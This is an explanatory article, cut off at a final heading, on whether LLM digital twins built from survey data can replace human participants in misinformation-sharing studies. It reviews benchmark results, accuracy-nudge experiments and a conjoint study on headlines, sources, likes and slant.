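# Can LLM digital twins stand in for people in studies of misinformation sharing?

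## What is an LLM digital twin, and why use one to study misinformation?

An LLM digital twin is a large language model (LLM) that answers questions as one particular person would. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, are programs that produce text after training on very large collections of writing. To make a twin, a researcher gives the model detailed data about a real person, usually their answers to a long survey, and then asks it new questions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a paper on building twins from socio-economic survey data, describes every twin as a "lossy representation" of its human, an incomplete copy whose answers need only be close enough to be useful. Twins are the most detailed kind of simulated respondent, a term for any language model that answers a survey in an assigned role, which can be as simple as "a 45-year-old woman from Ohio".

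Researchers who study misinformation have practical reasons to use digital twins. Human participants cost money and take time to recruit, and some may come away believing the false news they were shown. The same people also can't be shown many versions of a warning label without tiring or guessing the study's purpose. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models do not tire, and that researchers can survey them repeatedly or put them through harmful scenarios without ethical risk. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) suggests using twins more modestly, in pilot studies that help researchers choose which materials to test on people.

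The experiments that twins would replace usually record sharing intentions, which are people's ratings of how likely they would be to share an item, rather than actual sharing. From these ratings researchers compute sharing discernment: the average willingness to share true items minus the average willingness to share false ones. A person whose ratings on a seven-point scale average 4.0 for true headlines and 3.0 for false ones has a discernment of 1.0. A twin with averages of 6.0 and 5.0 has the same discernment but is much more willing to share both kinds of headline. So a twin can match its human on discernment or on overall willingness to share and still be badly wrong on the other. Overall willingness matters more to a researcher estimating how far a falsehood might spread, while discernment matters more to one studying how well people separate falsehoods from the truth.

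### Building a twin

The best-documented twins come from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset that Toubia and colleagues collected at Columbia University in early 2025. They recruited 2,509 Americans through Prolific, an online panel of paid research participants, in proportions that reflect the US population by age, sex and ethnicity. They invited these people back for three more surveys over the following month, and 2,058 completed all four. Those who finished spent an average of 145 minutes on the surveys and earned $37 each.

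The first three waves contained 500 questions. More than half (279) come from personality tests. Another 85 measure cognitive ability, 34 measure economic preferences such as aversion to risk, and 14 record demographic facts. Of the remaining 88, 48 come from classic experiments on biases in judgement and 40 ask whether the person would buy a given product at a given price. The fourth wave repeated these 88 to measure how consistently people answer the same question two or more weeks apart. None of the measures deals with news or social media, so when a twin rates a headline for sharing, the model has to extrapolate from the person's answers on other subjects, such as personality and politics.

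Turning the answers into a twin takes little machinery. For each person, a program merges the survey with the responses into a record that lists, in order, every question the person saw, the options on offer and the answer. It then converts the record into plain text. In the version that Peng and colleagues used, this text runs to about 128,000 characters, roughly the length of a novella. Below it goes the new survey, with the human's answers stripped out. If the human saw a randomly chosen version of a question, the twin gets the same version. An instruction to answer as that person completes the prompt. In condensed paraphrase, and with invented answers, it looks something like this:

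> Here are the answers one person gave to an earlier survey. Region: South. Age: 50 to 64. Political party: Independent. Talkative: disagree a little. (Several hundred more questions and answers follow.) Answer the new questions below as this person would. How likely would you be to share this article, from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely)? Give one number per question, in the format shown.

The model returns its answers in a fixed format, and software repeats the request if any are missing or off the scale. In their main tests, Peng and colleagues put each person's answers in the prompt and use one base model (the general language model underneath, here OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from April 2025) to respond on behalf of everyone. The model itself doesn't change in these tests, although they describe the twins as "trained" on each person's answers.

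To separate the effect of the personal data from that of the base model, Peng and colleagues ran the same prompt with different amounts of personal data. A full persona contains all of a person's earlier answers. A demographics-only persona contains just the 14 demographic facts, including age, sex, race, education, income, religion and political party. An empty persona contains nothing about the person, so its answers reflect the base model alone. If full personas matched people no better than empty ones, the 145 minutes of questions would not have made the twins more accurate.

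Any saving comes from reusing the data. Payments to the 2,058 people who finished came to about $76,000, but any researcher can now download the data and question the twins for the price of the computing. However, Peng and colleagues cannot release the participants' panel identities for privacy reasons, so outside researchers cannot ask the people behind the twins a new question and compare their answers with the twins'.

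*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) builds its twins from interviews instead. An AI voice interviewer talked with each of 1,052 US adults for about two hours. It followed an existing protocol covering their life story and views on current issues, and improvised follow-up questions. The transcripts, which average 6,491 words, go into the prompt in place of the survey answers used in Twin-2K-500. Open-ended interviews may bring out circumstances that a questionnaire doesn't ask about, and they let people dwell on what matters most to them.

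### Four yardsticks

Whether a twin resembles its human depends a good deal on the measure used. Peng and colleagues use four measures, which can give different results, as a small invented example shows. Four people rate their willingness to share a false headline on a scale from 1 to 7. Their ratings are 2, 3, 4 and 7, and their twins' ratings, in the same order, are 5, 3, 5 and 5.

Individual accuracy starts from the size of each miss:

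accuracy = 1 − (mean absolute deviation ÷ range of the scale)

The twins miss by 3, 0, 1 and 2 points, an average of 1.5. The scale runs from 1 to 7, a range of 6, so accuracy is 1 − 1.5/6 = 0.75.

Correlation across people measures whether people who give higher ratings also have twins that give higher ratings. It is 1 when the twins' answers rise in a straight line with the people's, and 0 when the two have no linear relation. Here it is 0.31. The second person's twin correctly gives a lower rating than the fourth person's twin, but the first person's twin gives a rating as high as any other twin's, even though the first person is the least keen of all.

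The people average 4.0 and the twins 4.5. Dividing this difference in means by the people's standard deviation (a measure of how widely their answers spread, here 2.16) gives 0.23. The twins' standard deviation is 1.0, so the ratio of standard deviations, twins to people, is 0.46. A ratio below 1 is called under-dispersion and means the twins differ from one another less than the people do.

To calculate accuracy and correlation, the researcher must compare each twin's answers with those of the person it models. Means and standard deviations can be compared between the two groups without matching individuals, which makes them easier to obtain and, as Peng and colleagues note, less informative.

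If a program that answers 4 every time replaced the four twins, it would miss by 2, 1, 0 and 3 points, so its accuracy would again be 0.75. Its average would match the people's exactly, even though it has no information about anyone and its answers never vary.

### What the first tests found

Early results looked good. Park and colleagues tested their interview twins on the General Social Survey, which covers Americans' attitudes and circumstances. In the 2024 version of the study, the twins reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when they retook the survey two weeks later. Toubia and colleagues' twins were 71.7% accurate, compared with 81.7% for people repeating their own answers, which gives a similar ratio of about 88%.

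Such a ratio is reasonable, since nobody should expect a twin to be more consistent than its human. But even random guessing gets a high ratio, because it scored 59.2% on the same Twin-2K-500 questions, which is 72% of human consistency. Peng and colleagues add that neither study ruled out leakage, in which a model reproduces a published finding because the finding was in its training text. They also note that Toubia and colleagues did not compare their twins with personas built only from demographics.

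The current version of the interview study, which Park and colleagues ran on the newer model Claude Opus 5.5, does include such comparisons. It counts a prediction as accurate only if it exactly matches the option the person chose, so its percentages are not comparable with those from Twin-2K-500. Predicting the sample's most common answer for everyone scored 59.3%, demographics-only simulations scored 60.4%, and interview twins scored 69.4%. People matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time when retested, so the interview twins closed half the gap between the most common answer and people's own consistency. Adding survey answers to the interviews raised the score to 72.8%. These results are evidence that rich data can help. However, the interviews covered material fairly close to the scored questions. Park and colleagues found that participants had stated the answer in their interviews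 for about one scored question in ten, and had given a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. An interview about someone's life is unlikely to help as much in predicting their response to an unfamiliar headline.

Park and colleagues also reported much higher correlations than Peng and colleagues later did. Most of the difference probably comes from whether the correlation is calculated across questions or across people. A researcher can correlate one person's answers to many questions with the twin's answers, or correlate many people's answers to one question with their twins' answers. Suppose one person rates three headlines 6, 4 and 1, another rates them 5, 3 and 2, and the model answers 6, 3 and 1 for both. Across headlines, the model's answers correlate with each person's at 0.97 or higher, because some headlines appeal to nearly everyone and others to hardly anyone. But for any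 given headline, the model gives the same answer for both people, so it captures none of the difference between them. Peng and colleagues count such cases as a correlation of zero.

General knowledge about the questions can raise a model's correlation within one person. Calculating the correlation across people removes that effect, so it measures only how well the model captures what distinguishes one person from the next. Peng and colleagues prefer the correlation across people because social scientists more often ask who is likely to do something, such as vote for a candidate or buy a product. The question of who shares false news is of the same type.

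### The overall benchmark

Between April and June 2025, Peng and colleagues invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part in at least one. The studies were preregistered, meaning the researchers filed their plans in advance, and they covered 164 outcomes, including the creativity of ideas and attitudes toward hiring algorithms. Two of the studies were about news sharing. One tested whether a reminder about accuracy changed what people were willing to share, and the other had people rate news items that varied on several features at once. In every study, the twins answered the same questions as their human counterparts. The averages over all outcomes were as follows.

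| What the model received | Individual accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full persona | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Empty persona | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

*Science Advances* published the study in September 2026, with the same main figures as the 2025 preprint. The published abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, reports the same 19 studies, 164 outcomes and average correlation of 0.20. The journal's news release, in Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, gives the same 1,784 participants. InternetUA's *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the published version, gives all four accuracy figures and the two largest correlations, which match the preprint's to three decimal places. In *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, Gupta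 (2026) wrote in *Science News* that twins do not yet replicate the views of the individuals behind them.

An accuracy of 0.748 on a seven-point scale means that predictions miss by about 1.5 points on average, enough to turn a neutral 4 into a fairly clear yes or no. It does not mean that three out of four answers are right. Sensible guesses near the middle of a scale tend to score well by this measure. If people's answers were spread evenly over a scale, a program that always chose the midpoint would have an accuracy of 0.75, and one that answered at random would have 0.67. Real answers are not spread evenly, and random responding in these studies scored 0.629.

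Adding hundreds of a person's answers to an empty persona raised accuracy from 0.734 to 0.748. On a seven-point scale, that reduces the average error by less than a tenth of a point. The gain is statistically significant but seems too small to be useful to a researcher. Compared with demographics-only personas, the gain was 0.002, which Peng and colleagues could not distinguish from chance (p = 0.37).

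The full persona has a clearer advantage in correlation, at 0.197 against 0.145. (The empty persona's 0.080 is above zero only because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question, and the model responded to the differences.) Peng and colleagues use an example to explain how richer data can improve correlation without improving accuracy. Two people with similar demographics rate a feeling at 2 and 4. Demographics-only personas might answer 3 for both, while full personas might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is one point off, but the full personas put the two people in the right order. Twins may therefore be more useful for ranking people than for predicting any one person's answer. Even the ranking is rough. A correlation of 0.197 corresponds to about 4% of the variation in people's answers, and Peng and colleagues liken it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

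The twins' average differed from the people's by 0.352 standard deviations, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues estimate that a survey of only ten people would have an error of about this size. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. This under-dispersion could be a serious problem for studies of misinformation, since a researcher may care most about the few people who would share almost anything, and an under-dispersed sample is most likely to lack those people. Under-dispersion is part of the first of five distortions that Peng and colleagues identify in twins.

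These figures are averages over very different topics, and the result for any one topic may be higher or lower. Correlations were higher for questions about cognitive skills and about how people deal with technology. They were lower for political questions, and lower still for questions where people might want to give a respectable answer. Decisions about sharing false news often involve both politics and a wish to look respectable, so the overall benchmark may well overstate how accurately digital twins predict them.

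## How do people weigh accuracy against other goals when they share news?

To share news as its human does, a digital twin has to copy a decision with several motives in it. People pass on a story because they think it is true, but also because it is funny, flatters their party, makes them angry or is likely to please their friends. One way to describe the decision is to add up these motives, each multiplied by a weight for how much the person cares about it:

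value of sharing = (w₁ × accuracy) + (w₂ × entertainment) + (w₃ × political fit) + (w₄ × emotional pull) + (w₅ × social reward) − cost of acting

In the simplest version, the person shares if the total is above zero. Accuracy means how accurate the story seems to the person, who often can't know whether it is true. Scoring accuracy from −1 (certainly false) to 0 (certainly true) makes apparent falsehood count against sharing. The other features can be scored from 0 to 1. The drawbacks of acting are effort and the risk of embarrassment.

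Suppose someone gives accuracy a weight of 3 and entertainment a weight of 2, and has a sharing threshold of 1. A dubious but very funny story scores −0.5 for accuracy, 0.9 for entertainment and 0 for everything else. After subtracting the threshold, its value is −1.5 + 1.8 − 1 = −0.7, so this person does not share it. Someone with the two weights swapped would value the same story at +0.7 and would share it. The ratio between the weights determines how much of one goal a person would give up for another. The first person would accept a drop of 0.2 in accuracy for a gain of 0.3 in entertainment.

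Researchers disagree about which weights are large. They also disagree about whether people apply all of them each time they decide.

### The gap between judging and sharing

The simplest explanation for why people share false news is that they believe it. Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, using about 1,000 Americans and 36 headlines from social media. Half the headlines were true and half false, and within each half equal numbers favoured Democrats and Republicans. The researchers randomly assigned participants either to judge whether each headline was accurate or to say whether they would consider sharing it.

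| Difference in "yes" answers | Judging accuracy | Considering sharing |
|---|---|---|
| True headlines minus false ones | 55.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Headlines favouring one's own party minus the other party's | 10.1 points | 19.3 points |

People could tell true headlines from false ones quite well, but this ability had little influence on what they would share. Only 16% of Republicans thought a false headline about migrants arrested with suicide vests was accurate, yet 51% would consider sharing it. PsyPost's *Truth sensitivity has a surprisingly minor role in misinformation susceptibility* describes four further experiments with 60 headlines, in which people were also less sensitive to truth when they considered sharing than when they judged accuracy.

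Belief therefore can't be the whole explanation. When Pennycook and colleagues asked another 401 people what mattered in deciding what to share, the participants rated accuracy well above being funny, surprising, interesting or politically agreeable. This counts against the idea that people care less about accuracy than about politics and other goals, which would mean a small w₁. However, people may rate accuracy highly because that is the respectable answer.

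### The case for inattention

Pennycook and colleagues argue that people do care about accuracy but often fail to think about it, because social media draws their attention to other things. In the supplement to *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, they model this by multiplying each weight by an attention term, which is 1 if the person considers that feature and 0 if not. In the example above, the first person would share the dubious story if they didn't think about accuracy, even with the same preferences, because its value would be 1.8 − 1 = 0.8.

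Researchers can test this account by reminding people about accuracy. The reminder should make people less willing to share false headlines if they care about accuracy but forget to consider it, and should change nothing if they don't much care.

Study 5 in the same paper tests the prediction, using a method that researchers later used with digital twins. Nearly 1,300 Americans, similar to the population in age, gender, ethnicity and region, rated how likely they would be to share 20 political headlines on Facebook. Before this task, one group rated the accuracy of a single non-political headline, supposedly to help with another study. A second group said whether they agreed that it is important to share only accurate and unbiased news. One control group rated how funny a headline was, to check whether any preliminary question would have the same effect, and another went straight to the sharing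 task.

The main analysis covers the 671 people who said they would ever consider sharing political content. With the six-point ratings rescaled to 0–1, the control groups averaged 0.480 for false headlines and 0.496 for true ones, so their discernment was close to zero. Rating one headline's accuracy lowered willingness to share false headlines by 0.08 and raised discernment by 0.054, about a quarter of a point on the original scale. The question about importance raised discernment by 0.038, although its effect on false headlines alone was not statistically significant. Rating a headline's funniness made no measurable difference. In two earlier experiments, discernment was 2.0 and 2.4 times as high with the same accuracy task as without it.

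The reminder gave no information about the headlines that followed, so these results are good evidence that inattention plays some part. Pennycook and colleagues also fitted their model to the data, assuming that people consider only two of three features at a time: apparent falsehood, political fit and humour. In the best fit, accuracy had at least as much weight as politics, and humour had much less. The model's predictions correlated with average sharing at 0.86 in one experiment and 0.80 in another.

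These weights describe an average person, however. Participants in the sharing task did not rate the headlines for accuracy, slant or humour, so the researchers used average ratings from other people. The results can't show how trade-offs differ between people, which a twin would have to capture. The estimates of attention also vary widely. In a version of the model that fitted equally well, the chance that someone considered accuracy without a reminder was 7% in one experiment and 61% in the other.

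A further experiment, Study 6, tried to measure how much each cause contributes. Some of its 710 participants rated the accuracy of every headline just before saying whether they would share it, while a control group only answered about sharing. Since nobody in the rating group could forget about accuracy, Pennycook and colleagues attributed the drop in false sharing between the groups to inattention. They then split the false sharing that remained according to whether people had rated the headline accurate (confusion) or inaccurate (deliberate sharing):

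- inattention: 51%
- confusion: 33%
- deliberate sharing: 16%

The last figure means that about 16% of the sharing of false headlines in the control group was deliberate, with people sharing headlines they judged inaccurate. It is not a percentage of all headlines or of all people.

The split is also less certain than it looks. Pennycook and colleagues devised this analysis after running the experiment. Someone who has just called a headline false may also be embarrassed to say they would share it, which would make inattention look more important and deliberate sharing look less important.

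Accuracy ratings may also be less reliable when people are thinking about sharing. Epstein, Sirlin and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Social Media Context Interferes with Truth Discernment*. Considering sharing might make people more careful, because they would not want to mislead others, or it might distract them. The study showed 3,157 American Facebook or Twitter users true and false headlines about politics and COVID-19. Some rated only accuracy, while others answered questions about both accuracy and sharing, in varying orders. According to MIT News' *On social media platforms, more sharing means less caring about accuracy*, people asked about sharing first were 35% worse at telling true from false, and those asked about sharing right after accuracy were 18% worse.

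In terms of the weighted sum, a person's accuracy score can change while they are deciding whether to share. Study 6 asked its questions in the order that produced the 18% loss, so some of what it counts as confusion may come from the procedure. The finding also matters for any survey, of people or of twins, that asks about belief and sharing together. It is weaker evidence about the long-term effects of social media. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* found no direct relation between the time Americans spend on popular platforms and their ability to tell truths from falsehoods.

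### Politics, emotion, reward and entertainment

*Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* points out that motives other than accuracy also apply to true news. True stories can be funny, infuriating or good for one's party too. A motive can explain why people share falsehoods in particular only if false stories satisfy it more often, or if it draws attention away from accuracy.

Political fit had a large effect on sharing in the first experiment above, at 19.3 points. That effect could come from loyalty to one's own party, hostility to the other, or a belief that stories favouring one's side are more likely to be true. In *Reducing Affective Polarization Does Not Affect False News Sharing or Truth Discernment*, Calianos, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested the role of hostility by experimentally improving people's feelings about the opposing party relative to their own. They found no measurable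 change in discernment or in intentions to share true or false news. Earlier evidence linking hostility to misinformation was largely observational, so it may have reflected other differences between hostile and less hostile people. The experiment does not rule out party loyalty, since someone can enjoy posting good news about their own side without disliking the other.

Emotion has a clearer connection with falsehood. Chen, Pennycook and Rand (2023) used factor analysis, which groups ratings that rise and fall together, and consistently found separate factors for how accurate a headline seems and how evocative it is. People were more willing to share headlines that scored higher on either. But evocative headlines were less likely to be true, so someone drawn to them will share more false news even without preferring falsehood. These are correlations, and evocative headlines may differ from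 others in many other ways. Three experiments in *Targeting Audiences' Moral Values Shapes Misinformation Sharing* (2024), with 1,653 people in all, come closer to a causal test. They tested whether misinformation spreads more easily when its content matches the audience's moral values, and the match did affect sharing.

Moral outrage may also give people a reason to share things they know to be false. Research discussed in Tech Policy Press' *Researchers consider the relationship between misinformation outrage and the sharing of content* suggests that an outraged post can signal loyalty to a party or a moral position whether or not the story is true. Such a post may therefore harm the sharer's reputation less than other misinformation. If this is right, reminders about accuracy will do little to reduce the sharing of outrageous stories. Pennycook and colleagues' finding that only 16% of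 false sharing was deliberate seems to weigh against this explanation, but they did not choose their headlines to provoke outrage, and the proportion could be larger among headlines that do.

People also share news to win approval, which platforms supply through likes and dislikes that don't depend on whether a post is true. *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms to halt the spread* reports six experiments, with 951 participants, that made social rewards and punishments depend on truth. People then shared considerably more true information relative to false. The researchers fitted a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence until it reaches a threshold. The fit indicated that participants gave more weight to evidence that helped them separate true from false. The weight people give to accuracy is therefore at least partly a response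 to incentives. The result is also compatible with inattention to accuracy, because rewarding truth also reminds people of it.

Habit is harder to represent as a weighted sum, because people who share out of habit may hardly weigh anything. *The Impact of Gratifications on Fake News Sharing Among Chinese Social Media Users* cites earlier research in which past habits were among the strongest predictors of future behaviour. A survey that asks people for a considered rating of each headline will probably miss much of habit's effect.

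Entertainment has received less attention in experiments on political news. In *Why do people share political information and misinformation online*, Perach et al. (2023) found that it was one of six sets of motives social media users reported, along with others such as political self-expression and attacking or manipulating people. In *When news is entertainment*, Bhalla, Ray and Taneja (2025) use it to explain why misinformation in India persists after corrections, since commercial pressures in the media industry shape what news people consume.

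The argument behind the twin experiments comes from an unpublished 2025 working paper cited by Peng and colleagues, *A Marketing Perspective on Misinformation Sharing*, by two of their own co-authors, Kristen Lane and Melanie Brucks. Lane and Brucks argue that the target audience shapes whether people focus on accuracy or on entertainment. In an earlier doctoral dissertation, *When Friends Don't Care About Facts*, Lane (2020) argued that the wish to belong drives people to share untrustworthy information. On this view, how a person trades accuracy against entertainment depends on the audience. They may check a story before sending it to colleagues but not before sending it to a group of friends.

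This doesn't necessarily conflict with the low weight on humour in Pennycook and colleagues' model, because their headlines were political and a story can be entertaining without being funny. For example, a report of a strange animal or an absurd crime can be worth sharing even if it isn't a joke.

### How well do accuracy reminders work?

The accuracy reminder has become the standard test of the inattention account, but its effect is so small that researchers have argued over whether it is reliable. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues, 2020) reported that a reminder improved discernment, the difference in people's willingness to share true and false headlines, for headlines about COVID-19. Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden repeated the test with 701 people in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?* (2021) and found no significant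 effect (p = 0.67). They then recruited 882 more people, following their two-stage plan. In the pooled data the effect was significant (p = 0.017, before any correction for testing twice) but very small. Discernment was 0.14 standard deviations with the reminder and 0.10 without it.

In *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread*, Pennycook and Rand (2022) combined all 20 experiments their group ran on accuracy prompts from 2017 to 2020, with 26,863 participants. Eleven of the experiments were unpublished, and including them reduces the risk that failed experiments were left out. On a scale from 0 to 1, average willingness to share false headlines was 0.341 without an accuracy prompt and 0.309 with one. For true headlines, the averages were 0.396 and 0.404, and the prompt had no significant effect.

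Discernment rose by 72%, a large percentage only because it was so low to begin with. The rise was 0.038 on the rescaled measure, or about a fifth of a point on a six-point scale. Willingness to share false headlines fell by about 10%, much less than the half attributed to inattention in Study 6. The smaller effect is understandable, since a single question at the start is a far weaker reminder than a question about every headline. Combining several reminders raised discernment by about 100%.

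The effect was larger among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, than in more representative samples. It was also larger among older, more reflective and more attentive participants, and smaller for sets of headlines where people already discriminated well between true and false news. Participants' politics had no robust influence across the 20 experiments, although in two of the early ones the improvement was about twice as large for Democrats as for Republicans (0.069 against 0.035).

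More recent results are mixed too. Calianos and colleagues found that a reminder could modestly improve discernment. When Peng and colleagues repeated Study 5 in 2025 with entertaining, non-political headlines, neither type of reminder improved discernment in people. Because there is no single human effect to reproduce, a twin that responds to reminders the same way for every kind of headline would be wrong for some of them.

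Less is known about how long the effect lasts. Pennycook and Rand found no significant decline from one headline to the next, but only tested this within a single survey session. Pennycook and colleagues' 2021 field test covers 24 hours. The researchers sent private messages to 5,379 Twitter users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two sites that fact-checkers rate as highly untrustworthy, and asked them to judge the accuracy of one non-political headline. The average quality of the news sites these users then linked to rose by 0.007 from 0.34, on a scale from 0 to 1. This probably understates the effect on those who saw the message, because many users may never have opened it. The planned analyses were flawed, so the researchers ran 192 alternatives, of which 82% showed a significant improvement.

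The improvement appeared in simple retweets but not in posts where users added their own words. Pennycook and colleagues interpret this as support for inattention, since retweeting takes less thought. The result would also fit if users were sharing out of habit and the message briefly interrupted it.

### Do people share what they say they would share?

Apart from the Twitter test, most of these experiments measure intentions to share, as nearly every study of digital twins does. There is some reason to trust these measures, because Mosleh, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Self-reported willingness to share political news articles in online surveys*, found that survey answers correlate with actual sharing on Twitter. Pennycook and colleagues describe the correlation across headlines as strong. They also note that in a large analysis of Twitter users, as in their first experiment, political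 alignment predicted sharing much better than truth did.

But a correlation across headlines shows only that the stories people say they would share tend to be the ones that spread, not that the people who express the strongest intentions share the most. The same distinction applies to digital twins, whose answers can be correlated with those of their human counterparts either across questions or across people.

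Responding to a headline also takes much less effort in a survey than on social media. Survey participants have to give an answer for every headline, while social media users can scroll past. Even in the Twitter test, whose users all had a history of sharing links to unreliable sites, only 47% of users' days included a link to any of the 60 news sites the researchers tracked.

Stated intentions can mislead researchers about who spreads false news. *Who shares fake news on social media?* compares intentions with actual sharing, using claims about vaccines and infertility in sub-Saharan Africa. For accidental sharing of false news, intentions alone showed no clear difference by age. But people aged 50 and over were 7.4 percentage points more likely than the youngest group both to state an intention to share and to act on it, and 10.2 points less likely to state one without acting. These differences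 largely cancelled out in the overall figure for intentions. Even if digital twins copied every person's stated intention perfectly, a researcher relying on them would miss that the older group did more of the sharing.

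## Do twins give the same weight to headline, source, popularity and political slant?

Digital twins can help researchers study how people weigh accuracy against other goals only if the twins weigh them in roughly the same way. Peng and colleagues tested this in one of their 19 studies, "Infotainment News Sharing", which measures how five features of an article affect people's and twins' willingness to share it. The headline had the largest effect on both groups. The number of likes made little difference to people but affected the twins nearly as much as the headline did. Political slant also affected the twins more than it affected people.

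### The articles

The study had 300 human participants, with an average age of 51, and their 300 twins. Each participant and twin rated how likely they would be to share each of 18 articles, from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely). Each article was only a profile that listed five features.

| Feature | Options |
|---|---|
| Headline | Two more entertaining, two less entertaining |
| Source | BBC News, PBS News, Reddit, Quora |
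| Likes | 20, 200 or 2,000 |
| Political slant | Conservative or liberal |
| Content type | Entertaining or informative |

People in a pretest found all four headlines entertaining, but two significantly more so. One of those two was about two old men who slipped out of their nursing home to go to a heavy metal festival, and the other was about a man in Kansas who wanted a judge's permission to fight his ex-wife with swords. The less entertaining headlines were about a stolen gold toilet and a Japanese billionaire with 20,000 applicants to be his girlfriend.

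These options can combine in 192 ways (4 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2). Each person saw 18 of the combinations, chosen so that the features varied as independently of one another as possible. Each of the four headlines appeared four or five times on average, with different sources and numbers of likes.

This is a conjoint study, a market research method in which people rate items that vary on several features at once. *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026), a paper on using language models as simulated customers in such studies, explains that the method treats a product as a bundle of features, each with some value to the buyer, and assumes that the buyer picks the bundle with the highest total. People asked directly can say that every feature matters, but their ratings can show otherwise. For example, someone who gives the gold toilet story a 5 whether it comes from the BBC or from Reddit shows that the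 source makes no difference to them, at least for that story.

Unlike the human participants, the model received the whole questionnaire in one prompt, including all 18 profiles and the later questions about likes and sources that people saw only after they had finished rating. It may therefore apply these features more consistently than a person working through a list.

### From ratings to weights

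For each person and each twin separately, Peng and colleagues fitted a linear regression, which finds the numbers that best reproduce the 18 ratings:

rating = baseline + headline + source + likes + slant + content type + error

Each term between the baseline and the error is a part-worth, the number of points that one option adds to or subtracts from that person's rating. Each feature has a reference option, whose part-worth is zero. For likes the reference is 2,000, so the part-worths of 20 and 200 show how much the rating changes when an article has that many likes instead of 2,000. The baseline is the predicted rating of an article with the reference option on every feature.

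Suppose a person's part-worths are 0 for 2,000 likes, −0.2 for 200 and −0.5 for 20. If they would rate an article with 2,000 likes at 4, the equation predicts a rating of 3.5 for the same article with 20 likes. Peng and colleagues measure how important a feature is to a person by its attribute range, the gap between its highest and lowest part-worths, which is 0.5 here. The range doesn't show the direction of the preference, since someone who rates obscure stories half a point higher than popular ones also has a range of 0.5.

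Part-worths are similar to the weighted motives in the previous section, but they don't separate how much a person cares about a motive, such as accuracy, from how well they think a post serves it. A person may have a low part-worth for BBC News because they don't care much about accuracy, or because they care a great deal but don't trust the BBC.

Like discernment, the part-worths also leave out general willingness to share, which ends up in the baseline.

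### The ranges compared

The table gives the average attribute range for each group. The percentages divide each range by the total of the five.

| Feature | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | 1.90 (55%) | 1.18 (32%) |
| Source | 0.62 (18%) | 0.58 (16%) |
| Likes | 0.39 (11%) | 0.99 (27%) |
| Political slant | 0.33 (9%) | 0.70 (19%) |
| Content type | 0.21 (6%) | 0.22 (6%) |

People and their twins differ significantly in the weight they give to headline, likes and slant, but not to source or content type. For people, the headline accounts for more than half of the total weight, far more than any other feature. The range for likes is two and a half times as large for twins as for people, and the range for slant is more than twice as large.

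Only the headline's effect is "flattened" among twins, although Peng and colleagues describe the effects of all the features that way. The five ranges add up to 3.45 points for people and 3.67 for twins, so the twins' ratings vary about as much overall, but the variation is spread more evenly across the features.

Twins differ less from one another than people do in how strongly they react to the headline. The standard deviation of headline ranges, inferred from the margins of error, is about 1.7 points among people and 0.5 among twins. Some people must have reacted to the headline far more than the average of 1.90, and others hardly at all.

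The mismatch on likes and slant is large even for simulated respondents. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) found that language models in conjoint experiments mimicked people fairly accurately on single features but were less reliable on how people combine features and on individual choices. Peng and colleagues' analysis can't detect problems with combinations or individual choices. Their equation assumes that a trusted source adds the same amount to every story, whereas a person might ignore the source of the gold toilet story but check it for the sword fight. They also compare part-worths between the two groups, not between each person and their own twin.

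### What people and twins would trade

Ranges show how much a feature matters but not what someone would give up for it. The average part-worths are more useful for that. The next table shows how much each change adds to the average rating.

| Change in the article | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Less entertaining to more entertaining headline | +0.74 | +0.60 |
| Untrustworthy to trustworthy source | +0.19 | +0.20 |
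| 20 to 2,000 likes | +0.12 | +0.98 |
| Conservative to liberal label | −0.07 | +0.29 |
| "Entertaining" to "informative" label | +0.06 | −0.07 |

These averages imply that popularity outweighs a poor source for the average twin but not for the average person, though Peng and colleagues do not calculate such trade-offs. Suppose two articles have the same headline, slant and content type, but one has a trustworthy source and 20 likes, while the other has an untrustworthy source and 2,000 likes. The average person would rate the trustworthy article 0.07 points higher (0.19 − 0.12), whereas the average twin would rate the popular one 0.78 points higher (0.98 − 0.20).

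Far fewer than 2,000 likes would make up for an untrustworthy source in the average twin's rating. Going from 20 likes to 200 adds 0.55 points to that rating. If multiplying the likes by the same factor always adds the same amount, an increase from 20 to about 46 would be enough.

Both people and twins favour a more entertaining headline from an untrustworthy source over a less entertaining one from a trustworthy source, people by 0.55 points and twins by 0.40. They differ when the more entertaining headline has 20 likes and the less entertaining one has 2,000. People still favour the entertaining article, by 0.62 points, but twins favour the popular one by 0.38.

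The preprint gives no margins of error for these averages, and people's preference of 0.07 for the trustworthy article could easily be due to chance. The difference between 0.12 and 0.98 is much less likely to be due to chance. It could mislead a researcher who used twins to study how far a network of fake accounts could boost a story by liking it. In this design, the effect of moving from 20 to 2,000 likes is about eight times as large in twins as in people.

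People's ratings differ by 1.90 points between their favourite and least favourite headline, but by only 0.74 between the more and less entertaining pairs. Much of the headline's influence therefore seems to have little to do with how entertaining the pretest participants found it. For example, one person may love heavy metal and another may find the gold toilet funnier than the sword fight. The twins' entertainment difference is fairly close to people's, at 0.60, but the twins seem to lack strong personal reactions to particular headlines.

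### Do people ignore the source?

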